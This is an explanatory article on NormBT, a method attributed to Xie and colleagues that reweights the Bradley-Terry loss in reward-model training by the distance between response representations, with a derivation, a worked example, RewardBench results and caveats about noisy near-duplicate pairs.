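Most reward models compute the score with a linear final layer, s = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the response. For a better response with representation h₁ and a worse one with h₂, b cancels:

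g = w·(h₁ − h₂)

The gradient of the loss −ln σ(g) with respect to w is then

−σ(−g)(h₁ − h₂)

and its size is σ(−g)·‖h₁ − h₂‖. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the representations.

The effect on the score gap is stronger still. If the representations stay fixed, a step of size η changes w by ησ(−g)(h₁ − h₂), so the gap grows by

ησ(−g)·‖h₁ − h₂‖²

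If two misordered pairs both have a gap of −1 but are at distances of 1 and 10, then with η = 0.01 the first gap moves to −0.993 and the second to −0.269. The second correction is a hundred times larger, although both pairs started with the same error.

Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit on the gradient for the layers below, which grows with distance under a smoothness assumption. Their measurements support the link. The correlation between distance and the size of the full gradient of the score gap was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and rose from 0.68 to 0.93 after some training for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. One such pair contains two programs for finding the largest prime factor that are identical except that one tests the wrong variable.

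The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distances and ε prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as a constant. Gradients at the final layer then depend only on prediction error. In the example, with μ = 5.5, the two gaps grow by 0.04 and 0.40. The distant pair still moves ten times as far, so the method reduces the imbalance without removing it.

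The table shows RewardBench accuracy after training on 80,000 pairs.

| Model and training data | Reasoning: plain loss | NormBT | Average: plain loss | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The paper reports an average of 75.24 for the plain Llama model on Unified-Feedback, but the model's four category scores average 74.70. Reasoning scores improved in every setting, as the derivation predicts, while scores in some other categories fell slightly. With five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning improved by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. On three other benchmarks, overall accuracy rose by 0.5, 1.1 and 4.1 points.

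Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, may be a simpler way to get part of the gain. It raised Gemma's reasoning accuracy on Unified-Feedback to 78.0, a gain about half as large as NormBT's. The running average is essential to NormBT. Without it, the model's overall accuracy fell to 67.8, well below its accuracy with the plain loss.

A small distance can also mean that two responses are near-duplicates and their recorded order is arbitrary. NormBT gives such pairs more weight, and Xie and colleagues warn that it can amplify noise. They used mostly curated comparisons and left out pairs with identical ratings. When adjacent grades are noisy, it is therefore safer to re-mark a sample of the closest pairs before increasing their weight.
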